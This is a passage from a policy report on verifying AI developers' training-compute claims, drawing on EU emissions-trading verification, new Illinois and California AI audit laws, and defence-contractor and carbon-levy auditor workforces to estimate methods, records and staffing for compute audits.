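The most direct test would be to have a second verifier repeat a random sample of verifications. Suppose the EU did this for 300 of the 8,757 installations' reports, or about 3.4%. If the second verifiers found material errors in 15 of them (5%), the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%, which would be precise enough to show whether verification was working reasonably well or badly.

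The repeat would have to meet a few conditions to be worth the money:

- The operator doesn't choose the second verifier or know in advance that there will be one.
- The second verifier starts from the operator's original draft and data, and sees the first verifier's conclusions only after writing its own.
- If the two disagree, a third expert decides who is right, because the second verifier can be wrong too.
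- Large installations have a higher chance of selection, and the supervisor adjusts the results for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

The sample should be random because an authority that inspects the plants it already suspects will find many errors but learn little about the rest. It makes sense to do both random and targeted checks and report the results separately.

There are too few compute audits for this kind of statistic. If ten developers submit claims in a year and repeat audits of all ten find no material error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After three years and 30 repeat audits with no material error, it could still be nearly 10%. A regulator that repeated only two audits a year would need 15 years to reach 30, and by then the training methods and most of the audit staff would have changed.

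A supervisor can learn more by counting the errors found in each audit. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A supervisor could apply the same arithmetic to the errors found by two independent audits of one compute claim. No source proposes this for compute, so the following is an illustration.

Suppose the first auditor finds 12 errors in a developer's records and the second finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The first auditor found eight of the second's ten, so its detection rate is about 80%. If its 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are about 15 errors altogether:

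total errors ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the auditors found 14 different errors, so they probably both missed about one. If they had found only three errors in common, the estimated total would be 40, and the supervisor should worry about both audits.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is never quite true. Both auditors will notice a wrong date and both may overlook a subtle mistake in utilisation, so the estimate is usually too low. The method also treats small and large errors alike and, like any repeat audit, can't detect falsified logs. Still, one extra audit would give a supervisor something to measure from the first year.

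Giving all auditors' staff the same exam could also provide data. If five auditors each examine the same invented training run with 20 planted errors, the supervisor has 100 results to compare. The results would show which kinds of error auditors tend to miss. They would be weaker evidence of how carefully staff work when a paying client is in a hurry, because the staff would know they were being tested.

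### Looking for manipulation in the figures

A statistician can sometimes detect manipulation without visiting a plant. In Gujarat, for example, the false readings clustered just under the legal limit. This test is harder to use in the EU ETS because an operator usually saves money with each tonne it hides, so it has no single number to aim for. A few thresholds are exceptions, such as the 500,000 tonnes above which the materiality level tightens for airlines. A cluster of airlines just below that threshold would deserve a closer look, although some might have a legitimate reason to be there.

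A better test for power stations would compare reported emissions with something that others measure, such as the electricity sold to the grid. Suppose a coal plant reports 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for four years, then changes verifiers and reports 0.88 in the fifth. If its coal and equipment stayed the same, the authority should ask why the figure fell. One plant might have a good explanation, but if the ratio regularly fell after operators changed verifiers, that would suggest they were shopping for lenient ones.

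Operators who choose to change verifiers may differ from those who don't, so mandatory rotation offers a cleaner comparison. Researchers could check whether the number of findings rises when a lead auditor reaches the five-year limit and a new one takes over. If it does, the previous auditors had probably stopped noticing some problems. Since the firm usually stays the same, the comparison wouldn't show much about changing firms.

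A regulator could compare compute claims by operations per kilowatt-hour. At the earlier figure of about 15 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, a run at 40% utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. A developer that claims only 6 × 10¹⁷ on the same chips has either run them inefficiently or left out some of the compute. The ratio doesn't distinguish between the two, but it would help the regulator decide which claim to examine first.

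The direction of errors is also informative. Honest mistakes in chip-hours or number formats can make a total too high or too low. If both directions were equally likely, at least 15 of 20 errors would favour the developer only about 2% of the time. But honest mistakes may lower the total more often than they raise it, because forgetting a training phase always lowers it. A fairer test would compare errors in claims near the threshold with errors in claims far above it, where developers have less to gain from a low number.

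### What a compute scheme should record from its first year

The EU ETS lost years of useful evidence because verification reports had no common format in the second trading period. Germany had a standardised electronic system, but its form had no dedicated space for verifiers' recommendations or for following up the previous year's findings, according to the European Court of Auditors. A compute scheme could avoid this by deciding what to record before the first audit, and the following list gives an example.

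| Record | What the supervisor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The developer's figure before the audit and the final figure | How much the audit changed |
| Every error, with its size, direction and cause | Which errors are common and whether they favour developers |
| Who found the error: developer, auditor, repeat auditor or authority | What the first audit missed |
| Planned hours, actual hours and price | Whether the auditor could afford to do the work |
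| Each change of auditor, the reason, and any audit that ended early | Whether developers replace strict auditors |
| Findings from the previous audit and what the developer did about them | Whether anyone acts on the results |
| Results of random repeats, separate from targeted checks | An estimate of the errors that remain |

The first row is probably the most important. The developer should file its figure with the regulator before the auditor starts, so that nobody can later replace it with the corrected one. Developers might object that this exposes innocent mistakes. The regulator could promise not to penalise errors that the developer corrects during the audit, unless it finds evidence of fraud. Without that promise, developers would have a reason to hide problems from their auditor.

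A low number of corrections shouldn't automatically count in an auditor's favour. An auditor could improve its record by ignoring small errors, and a developer could improve its own by having a consultant correct the claim before the audit. If supervisors rewarded auditors for finding more errors, they would get long lists of trivial ones. Repeat audits help with both problems because they measure what the auditor missed.

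The accreditation body should automatically receive every audit report and have access to the auditor's working papers. That would avoid the gap the Court found between authorities and accreditation bodies, at very little cost. For compute, one named person at the accreditation body could be responsible for reading and comparing all ten or so reports each year.

Reporting shouldn't take much of the auditors' time. When the European Commission (2025) revised the Article 21 questionnaire, it decided not to ask countries for shipping data that it could collect from an existing automated system. A compute regulator could likewise take chip-hours and dates from the developer's filing and ask the auditor only for what the audit changed.

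Publication is more difficult because, with ten claims a year, competitors could guess which developers were involved from a table showing one negative opinion and two large corrections. The regulator could publish totals for three years at a time and give researchers access to the details under confidentiality agreements. It should publish the results of the random repeats even if they are embarrassing, since a supervisor that can withhold bad results has the same incentive problem as an auditor paid by its client.

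## What AI audit laws and standards of 2025 and 2026 ask of auditors

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed two laws on who may audit AI. These audits deal mainly with safety practices, and none of the three laws requires auditors to give an opinion on a compute claim. Illinois does use compute to decide which developers need an auditor.

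### Registration, certification and accreditation

AI companies and auditors often use these words loosely. The difference lies in what somebody checks before the auditor starts work.

- **Registration** puts an auditor on a list. The authority may ask for contact details and a description of services, and it can strike off auditors who break the rules, but it needn't test whether they can do the work.
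- **Certification of individuals** confirms that a person has passed an exam or met other criteria. It doesn't show whether that person's employer allows enough hours for a proper audit.
- **Certification of a management system** confirms that an organisation has procedures for managing something, such as quality or AI. The certificate belongs to the company under audit.
- **Accreditation** confirms that a firm is competent to do a stated type of checking. In the EU ETS, it requires assessors to watch the firm at work.

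The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for firms that certify AI management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess those firms. A developer could therefore truthfully say that an accredited firm had audited its AI management, even if nobody had recalculated its training compute.

The British government is starting with individuals. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it plans a code of ethics and a skills framework that could later support professional certification or registration. Certifying individuals would suit compute auditing fairly well, since many of the skills are easy to test in an exam. But a certified engineer can still work for a firm that wants to please its client, so someone would have to supervise the firms too.

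### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor nobody approves

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on the most advanced AI, but neither requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026), a "large frontier developer" must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's rules on frontier AI frameworks. These frameworks are documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon.

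The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the first chamber passed, requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm with no engineers of its own could apparently qualify if it had used such contractors before.

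The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency can approve or remove one. If a developer hired an obviously unsuitable firm, the attorney general could presumably argue that no proper audit had taken place. The developer would then risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act has no penalty for the auditor, which could still audit other developers.

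The Act's independence rules bar the auditor and the audited company from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee from depending on the result. They don't require auditor rotation or a waiting period for former employees. The Act doesn't expressly stop a consultancy from auditing procedures it helped to write, but it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may rule this out.

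It's unclear what happens if an employee of the auditor owns shares in the developer. The ban covers the two companies, while the audit report must list any conflicts of interest of the people involved. On a literal reading, the engineer with $3 million in shares from the earlier example could take part if the report disclosed them, although the EU ETS rules would exclude her.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may make auditors read them only on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are inconvenient when auditing a policy document, but they could severely hamper a compute audit, because an auditor has to compare thousands of job records with invoices, and an independent reviewer has to see the evidence afterwards. A compute rule should at least guarantee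 auditors a secure computer on site, with their own software and a place to store their working papers.

The report would look familiar to an emissions verifier because it lists everyone involved and includes an explanation of the method and the lead auditor's signature. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither term. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

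Illinois also charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. The money goes to the state agency and not to the auditors, but it's a precedent for a levy on developers, which seemed the best way to pay for compute audits.

### The 10²⁶ threshold that the auditor may never see

Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

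This threshold is in the Act's definitions, but the audit covers a different section, on frameworks and transparency reports, so nobody has to audit the compute figure itself. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, which covers owners, offices and contact details, not compute.

An auditor might still have to look at compute indirectly. Suppose a developer has published transparency reports for two frontier models but not for a third, which it says took only 9 × 10²⁵ operations. To conclude that the developer published every required report, the auditor must either check that number or take it on trust. The right to "reasonably necessary" materials should cover the training records, but an auditor hired for its knowledge of AI safety may not know how to use them.

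The larger problem is that only companies that admit to crossing the threshold will hire an auditor. Consider a company that has trained just one large model, on 100,000 H100s for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company needs a yearly audit if its revenues are high enough. If the company calculates 35% utilisation instead, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁵, so the Act requires no audit and no auditor will check the calculation.

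This matters more for newcomers than for companies that already have a model well above 10²⁶ operations, which need an auditor anyway. One remedy would be to set a lower threshold for the compute audit than for the safety duties. For example, a company that had used more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations could be required to file an audited compute claim, even if it said it was exempt from everything else. This rule would miss a company that understated its compute by more than half, but such a large error should be easier to detect from chip purchases or electricity use.

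Illinois and the EU may also count operations differently, because the Illinois definition doesn't mention the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data for it. The EU total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, but the developer could argue that the Illinois total was only 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. An auditor working for both authorities would have to report two totals and explain the difference.

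Within the United States, one total of training compute might be enough for several state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely following those in California and New York.

### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The registry law regulates those who offer audits but doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

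California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. This could include an audit of how a developer tracks its training compute, since the developer must track it to know whether it has crossed California's threshold. The law doesn't mention compute, so this is only one possible reading.

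To register, an auditor provides its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. It must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law doesn't require the agency to interview staff or watch an audit, and the registry must carry a prominent notice that registration isn't an endorsement by the state.

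That notice is sensible, because registration shows very little about competence. A firm with no experience of training clusters could probably register as a compute auditor by filling in the form honestly. The law does require each audit team, as a whole, to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the agency would normally learn of a breach only after something had gone wrong and somebody had complained.

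California's rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit.

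An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the client within 12 months after an audit. The legislature dropped this ban, so a lead auditor can now sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer days later. This could be a common temptation, because so few people can audit compute and developers can pay them far more than audit firms can.

Auditors must keep the documents behind their conclusions for at least 10 years. These records would be very useful for checking old audits, but the requirement may be hard to combine with the Illinois rules, which let a developer forbid copying. A firm that wanted to use one set of evidence in both states would need to settle this in its contract.

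The agency may investigate complaints and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or object. For accountants in good standing, California's accountancy board investigates complaints, and the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and staff competence if they comply with their profession's standards. Accountants know how to audit data, and their professional rules don't allow them to take on work they can't do. But it's doubtful that an accountancy board could tell if an accountant had misjudged a cluster's utilisation.

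A registry can be expensive to run even if it doesn't test auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year. Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and the fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000–100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a compute specialist with two clients.

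### California's designated verifiers

The second law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation. It creates a category of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the Government Operations Agency designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and proposed methods, along with documents that let the agency check what they say. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and has no operational dependence on the company it assesses. An IVO can charge that company market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

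The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds include false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The EU's emissions rules don't list cybersecurity separately as a ground for suspension, but any rules for compute auditors should, because these auditors would hold information that competitors and foreign governments want.

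The law leaves out regular supervision. An IVO reports once a year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, which is a much weaker check than a yearly visit with witnessing. The agency could require such visits through its criteria, and it would be worth doing so from the beginning.

Developers don't have to use an IVO. Their main incentive to do so is that if somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Earlier versions offered developers much more protection. The first one on AI made certification a defence against liability for injury or damage, and the next reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final version seems better for honest auditing, because a certificate that protected developers from lawsuits would give them a strong incentive to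 choose lenient auditors.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a commission on AI standards, which, according to the California State Assembly, would have published minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The agency must instead consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Such a group could write a method for measuring training compute, which auditors badly need, but it is not required to.

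The first Illinois audits are due from the day California's criteria must be ready, a year before the registry has to open. Developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors before any state has assessed an auditor.

### The Commission and its experts

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. These experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The Commission both decides who is qualified and relies on their work, whereas the EU ETS separates these two roles.

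The Commission can check a provider's compute figure, because providers must document their training compute and the Commission can ask for the documentation. But it doesn't have to check every claim, so a provider can't know whether anyone will ever look at its figure.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to have qualified external evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator in time. These evaluators study what a model can do, so their results wouldn't show whether it took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

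The table compares these arrangements with the EU ETS.

| Scheme | Competence | Independence | Who approves and removes auditors | Is compute covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS | Detailed criteria for each role, with observation at work | No help with the client's monitoring; lead auditors take a break after five years | National accreditation body | No, emissions only |
| Illinois audit | "Demonstrated competence" and experience of hiring safety experts | No financial interest in either direction | Nobody; the developer chooses | Only indirectly |
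| California registry | Team must have the necessary skills | No audit of one's own work; one-year wait for some former employees | State agency keeps the list but needn't test anyone | Not mentioned |
| California IVOs | Expertise in assessing AI risks | No operational dependence on the client | State agency, under criteria due by 2028 | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge of AI and of management systems | General ISO rules on impartiality | Accreditation body | No |
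| Commission's experts | Relevant technical expertise | Independent of AI providers | European Commission | Yes, if the Commission asks |

Illinois requires audits and California is building a system to check auditors in advance, but no American scheme does both. If Illinois accepted audits only from IVOs, the combined system would be much closer to the EU ETS, although it would still lack witnessing and anything like peer evaluation.

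### Public inspectors instead of private auditors

A state could avoid much of this by employing the auditors itself. Civil servants don't lose a client when they report a problem, and they don't need accreditation or ownership checks.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments tend to do this. It compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software, and divides an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

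Public bodies were generally more involved where information was highly sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to check, the risks were very uncertain, and outsiders could be seriously harmed. They also had a larger role in industries with few companies. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that only require asking a model questions.

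It isn't obvious whether private firms or public inspectors should audit compute. The paper lists CO₂ under governance, which suggests that private firms could also count operations, since the work is similar. But the conditions for compute are closer to those that favour public inspectors, because training records are highly confidential, utilisation is expensive to check, and only a handful of companies train models of this size.

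The comparison is also limited as evidence. Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry and assume that successful regimes match their auditors to the conditions. They acknowledge that they didn't measure whether public inspectors find more errors than private auditors.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit. Their main reply to the case for public inspectors is that society shouldn't depend entirely on governments having enough technical expertise, staff and flexibility. This objection is serious for compute because an inspectorate has to compete with AI developers for the same engineers, usually on civil service salaries, and may take years to approve new posts while training methods change every few months. Stein and colleagues themselves estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public employees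 to audit advanced AI.

That number is for all AI audits, however. With about ten compute claims a year, an inspectorate for compute alone would be far smaller.

Public inspection can also fade away, as Britain's on-the-spot checks for the EU ETS largely did between 2008 and 2012. A yearly audit that the law requires and developers pay for is harder to cut than inspections funded from a ministry's budget. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public bodies partly through industry fees, which would help. A government that wants to attract AI companies could still tell its inspectors to be lenient with them.

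For compute, it seems best to divide the work between private auditors and a public inspectorate according to the evidence each can obtain. Private auditors can trace the chip-hours and tokens of a declared run because the developer gives them access by contract. They can't force a cloud company or an electricity supplier to hand over its records, where a hidden run is most likely to show up. An inspectorate with the legal power to demand those records could look for undeclared runs and repeat a few of the private audits each year. The repeat audits would keep its staff in practice, so they could still judge an auditor's work on a claim close to the threshold.

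## Could enough compute auditors exist? Two earlier build-ups and an estimate

Private audit firms and a public inspectorate would both need people who can check a training run, and so far hardly anyone does this work. Two recent schemes also had to build a workforce by a deadline. The EU's carbon border levy needs verifiers for the emissions of imported goods, and the US defence department wanted assessors to check its contractors' cybersecurity. The American scheme gained hundreds of assessors within months, but the government suspended the requirement before most contractors needed one. The first European verifiers were expected to be accredited only a few months before their work had to start.

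### Verifiers for the carbon border levy

From 2026, importers must declare emissions under the levy, officially the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). They can use a factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked the figures. Otherwise, they must use default values, according to EPA Ireland's *Accreditation and Verification*. The first declarations are due by 30 September 2027, according to European Accreditation's *The EU CBAM and the Role of Accreditation*.

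In 2026 the accreditation bodies needed several months of training before they would begin training verifiers, according to *Verification of emission*, a Luxembourg government page (environnement.public.lu) that warns of a temporary shortage. In *CBAM verification*, DEKRA, a company that sells verification, gives September 2026 as the likely date of the first accreditations.

Verifiers can't start on a factory's 2026 emissions until January 2027, so they have nine months to do all the work. EURANIMI, an importers' association, says there are too few verifiers for the on-site audits and wants a later deadline, according to SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension as verification bottlenecks create uncertainties*. Luxembourg's warning makes the complaint more credible, although importers would want more time anyway.

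Accreditation bodies were a bottleneck too. *State of play CBAM accreditation*, a list apparently from mid-2026, shows that 24 had agreed to accredit levy verifiers but only 13 were ready for applications. Seven had agreed to take applicants from outside the EU, and four were already doing so. A body that lacks the capacity for a foreign applicant can turn it away, but the European Commission requires it to give reasons and name other bodies that might help.

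Sweden stretched its capacity by signing an agreement with Ukraine's accreditation agency. Semenova reports in *The technical details of SWEDAC’s accreditation of CBAM verifiers have been announced* that the Ukrainian agency works as a subcontractor and has no influence on the decisions. An EU accreditation body could sign a similar agreement with an American one for compute audits in California.

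Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, thought demand for verifiers under the levy was hard to forecast because it wasn't clear how many factories would ask for verification, according to GMK Center. A firm that doesn't know how many clients it will have may delay hiring.

The default values made the expected shortage of verifiers somewhat less serious. The EU adds a mark-up to them, presumably to encourage the use of real data, but it reduced the mark-up for 2026 and 2027, partly because of the shortage. The lower mark-up helps importers who can't find a verifier, but it also makes verification less worthwhile, so it may slow the growth of the workforce.

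Compute audits could also use a default value, although no source proposes one. Suppose the regulator assumed 60% utilisation for any developer without a full audit. A run on 10,000 H100s for 15 days would count as 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an auditor would need to check only the chips, the dates and the number format to confirm that it stayed below the EU's threshold. A 24-day run would count as 1.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the developer's real utilisation was 45%, the true total would be below it, so the developer would have a reason to pay for a full audit. Experts who can judge utilisation would then work only on runs where it could change which side of the threshold the total falls on.

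### Assessors for American defence contractors

The US defence department used to let contractors assess their own cybersecurity. Its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors didn't consistently follow the rules, so in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A contractor that handles certain sensitive defence information would have to hire an outside organisation every three years to check whether it meets 110 security requirements.

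GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the training route. A candidate first becomes a certified professional, who can help with assessments while a certified assessor makes all final decisions. The candidate can then qualify as an assessor. Lead assessors need five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, plus a recognised qualification.

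The next table combines figures from GAO, the trade publication ExecutiveGov, Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026), and The Cyber AB (2026), the programme's accreditation body.

| Date | Assessor organisations | Certified assessors | Contractors certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | – |
| May 2026 | 103 | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | 1,013 | 1,717 |
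| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 |

The number of assessors grew by 60% in six months. The number of organisations grew more slowly, partly because each must pass a government assessment of its own cybersecurity before it can assess others. In December 2025, 14 organisations were waiting for that assessment and another 14 had passed it but not yet been authorised. Compute auditing might also have trained auditors before it has accredited firms to employ them.

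CMMC grew quickly after a slow start. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021, completed the main rule in October 2024 and began putting the requirements into contracts in November 2025. The Cyber AB complains of a three-year pause while the government wrote the rules.

The assessors also had a written standard to learn. Contractors had been required to follow the underlying security rules since 2017, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026). Officials told GAO that when such a standard changes, revising the courses and exams can take up to a year. Training methods for AI models change faster than that, so an exam for compute auditors' staff should test whether they can apply principles to new examples, and not rely on a fixed syllabus.

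Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks* describes a 2025 audit that found critical weaknesses in how the programme authorised assessor organisations. The DoD inspector general's office (DoD OIG) recommended making The Cyber AB check that every authorised organisation had signed its agreement and code of conduct. People setting up a scheme in a hurry can evidently skip even simple checks, and judging whether an auditor understands sparse models is much harder than checking for a signature.

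### Was there a shortage of assessors?

Summit 7, which sells CMMC services, argues that there were plenty. Its estimate assumes that a team of two completes two assessments a month, and that each assessment needs a separate quality check, which takes a quarter of another assessor's month. Two assessments therefore use 2.5 people. With 1,013 assessors, of whom only half are active, the capacity is about 405 assessments a month:

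(1,013 × 0.5 / 2.5) × 2 ≈ 405

Contractors completed only 279 certifications in June 2026, even though that was a record. Summit 7 concludes that too few contractors were ready for an assessment. The company has a commercial interest in telling contractors to prepare, but its assumptions are fairly cautious and it publishes them.

Certifying every contractor would take many more assessors. One IT company's chief executive told ExecutiveGov that about 100,000 companies were supposed to reach this level and that roughly 1% had. Assessing 100,000 companies every three years means about 2,800 assessments a month. On Summit 7's assumptions, that would take about 3,500 active assessors, seven times as many as it counted as active in June.

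So there were plenty of assessors for the contractors who came forward early, but there would have been too few if the rest had followed quickly. For medium and large companies alone, the department expected 135 assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, according to Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024). The Cyber AB thought the workforce would be large enough by the end of 2028. GAO found that the department had no plan in case it wasn't, though officials intended to grant waivers.

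### How the Pentagon removed the demand

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the next phase, which would have made outside assessments a general requirement from 10 November. It also told contracting officers to remove the requirement from existing contracts, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Contractors still had to follow the security rules, but mostly went back to checking their own compliance.

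Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* gives the cost to small companies as the official reason for the pause. The department had once estimated that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000. In November, the head of a five-person company told Congress that he had been quoted almost $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The pause was still in force when he testified.

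Cost is less of a threat to compute audits because the clients are much richer. A $300,000 audit would add about 4% to the cost of training a model at the EU's threshold. But governments can postpone a requirement for other reasons, and auditors would suffer even if the postponement were sensible.

About 80% of CMMC's assessor organisations are small businesses, and The Cyber AB warns that they couldn't survive another long interruption. The Phase 2 pause's effect on demand looks moderate so far. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 22% of contractors in a summer survey by the assessment company Redspin had delayed certification or slowed down considerably. Many large contractors still wanted their suppliers certified. Compute auditors would have no second source of demand like this, so the fund that pays for audits should also pay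 accredited firms for practice audits when there is little real work.

### How many people compute audits would need

No law yet requires an audit of every compute claim, so estimates of demand depend on what such a law would cover. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold, in which case the earlier example of ten audits a year could easily be too low. A developer might also need a new opinion when it trains a model further, or when it wants to show that a model stayed just below the threshold.

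The two illustrations in the table assume that each person has 150 chargeable days a year, with the remaining working days going on training, administration and gaps between jobs.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 60 | 200 |
| Auditor-days per claim | 60 | 120 |
| People on audit teams | 24 | 160 |
| Independent reviewers (10% extra) | 2.4 | 16 |
| Repeat audits of 20% of claims | 4.8 | 32 |
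| Accreditation bodies' assessors | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **about 32** | **about 214** |

The low case assumes that 20 developers each submit three claims and that a team of four spends three weeks on each claim. For the accreditation bodies, the low case assumes five audit firms that each need 30 assessor-days a year, and the high case assumes 15 firms that each need 60. If there were ten claims a year at 60 person-days each, the audit teams would need only four people.

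Rotation adds little to the number of auditors needed. A firm with two lead auditors can follow the EU ETS rule by having them swap clients every five years. A firm with only one can't, so an accreditation body should require at least two.

The timing of claims matters more. If developers submitted half of the 60 claims in the same three months, the audit teams would need 48 people during that period instead of 24. The border levy has this problem because all its declarations share one deadline. Claims about AI models would probably be less concentrated, but developers sometimes release competing models within days of each other. The regulator could spread out the work by letting auditors check chip-hours and tokens during training, before the developer submits its claim.

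CMMC added 380 assessors in six months, more than the total number of people in the high estimate. But it could recruit from the whole cybersecurity profession, while compute auditors would need to recruit at least some of their staff from a much smaller field.

### Where the staff could come from

The next table lists seven possible sources. The times are rough guesses at how long a good candidate would need before joining a team as a full member, assuming courses and mock audits exist.

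| Source | What they know already | What they lack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance engineers at developers and chip makers | Utilisation, number formats, training software | Auditing, and often independence | 3–6 months |
| Supercomputing centres | Schedulers, job records, measuring real speeds | Recent methods of training language models | 3–6 months |
| Cloud capacity and billing teams | Chip-hours, invoices, customers' usage | Knowledge of what each job computed | 6 months |
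| Reviewers of hardware benchmarks | Testing manufacturers' claims about speed | Experience of long runs and incomplete records | 3–6 months |
| IT and financial auditors | Evidence, sampling, testing controls | Knowledge of chips and AI training | 6–12 months |
| Emissions verifiers | Materiality, site visits, working under accreditation | Knowledge of chips and AI training | 6–12 months |
| Government AI institutes | How advanced models work | Auditing, and independence from the authority in some cases | 3–6 months |

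Supercomputing centres look like a particularly promising source of auditors. Many research groups share a machine, so the staff have to account for who used which chips and for how long. They also investigate why programs run slowly, which is close to checking a utilisation claim. Many work for universities or public bodies and have no shares in AI developers. Their main gap is in language model training, which differs from scientific simulation, so they would have to learn about sparse models and reinforcement learning.

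Performance engineers know the most about utilisation, but they are the most likely to own shares in a developer or want to work for one again. Reviewers of hardware benchmarks can have a similar conflict of interest if they work for a competing manufacturer.

IT auditors, financial auditors and emissions verifiers could do much of the remaining work. There are many of them, and they know how to trace a figure back to its source. A compute audit consists largely of doing this with invoices and job records. Few of them could become technical experts in a year, but most members of an audit team don't need that expertise.

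Two of CMMC's rules could be useful for this mixture of people. A lead assessor needs three years of audit experience, but it needn't come from CMMC itself, so experienced auditors could qualify when the programme was new. A compute scheme could similarly count years spent auditing banks or cement works. CMMC also lets certified professionals work on real assessments before they qualify as assessors. Under a similar rule, an engineer from a supercomputing centre could learn auditing on the job.

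The first trainers are harder to find. CMMC's training organisation approved 80 provisional instructors, and a government team assessed the first assessor organisations. For compute, a government AI institute could run the first mock audits and hand them over to private staff once enough had qualified.

### What laboratory salaries do to recruitment

Suppose an AI developer offers a performance engineer $600,000 a year. An audit firm that matched the offer would have to earn $4,000 per chargeable day just to cover the salary. If everyone on a 60-day audit cost that much, salaries would take $240,000 of a $300,000 fee.

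A mixed team is much cheaper. If the engineer works on the audit for 12 days and colleagues who earn $150,000 a year do the other 48, the salaries come to $96,000. The firm could then match a developer's pay for its few specialists and still have money left for travel, secure computers and insurance.
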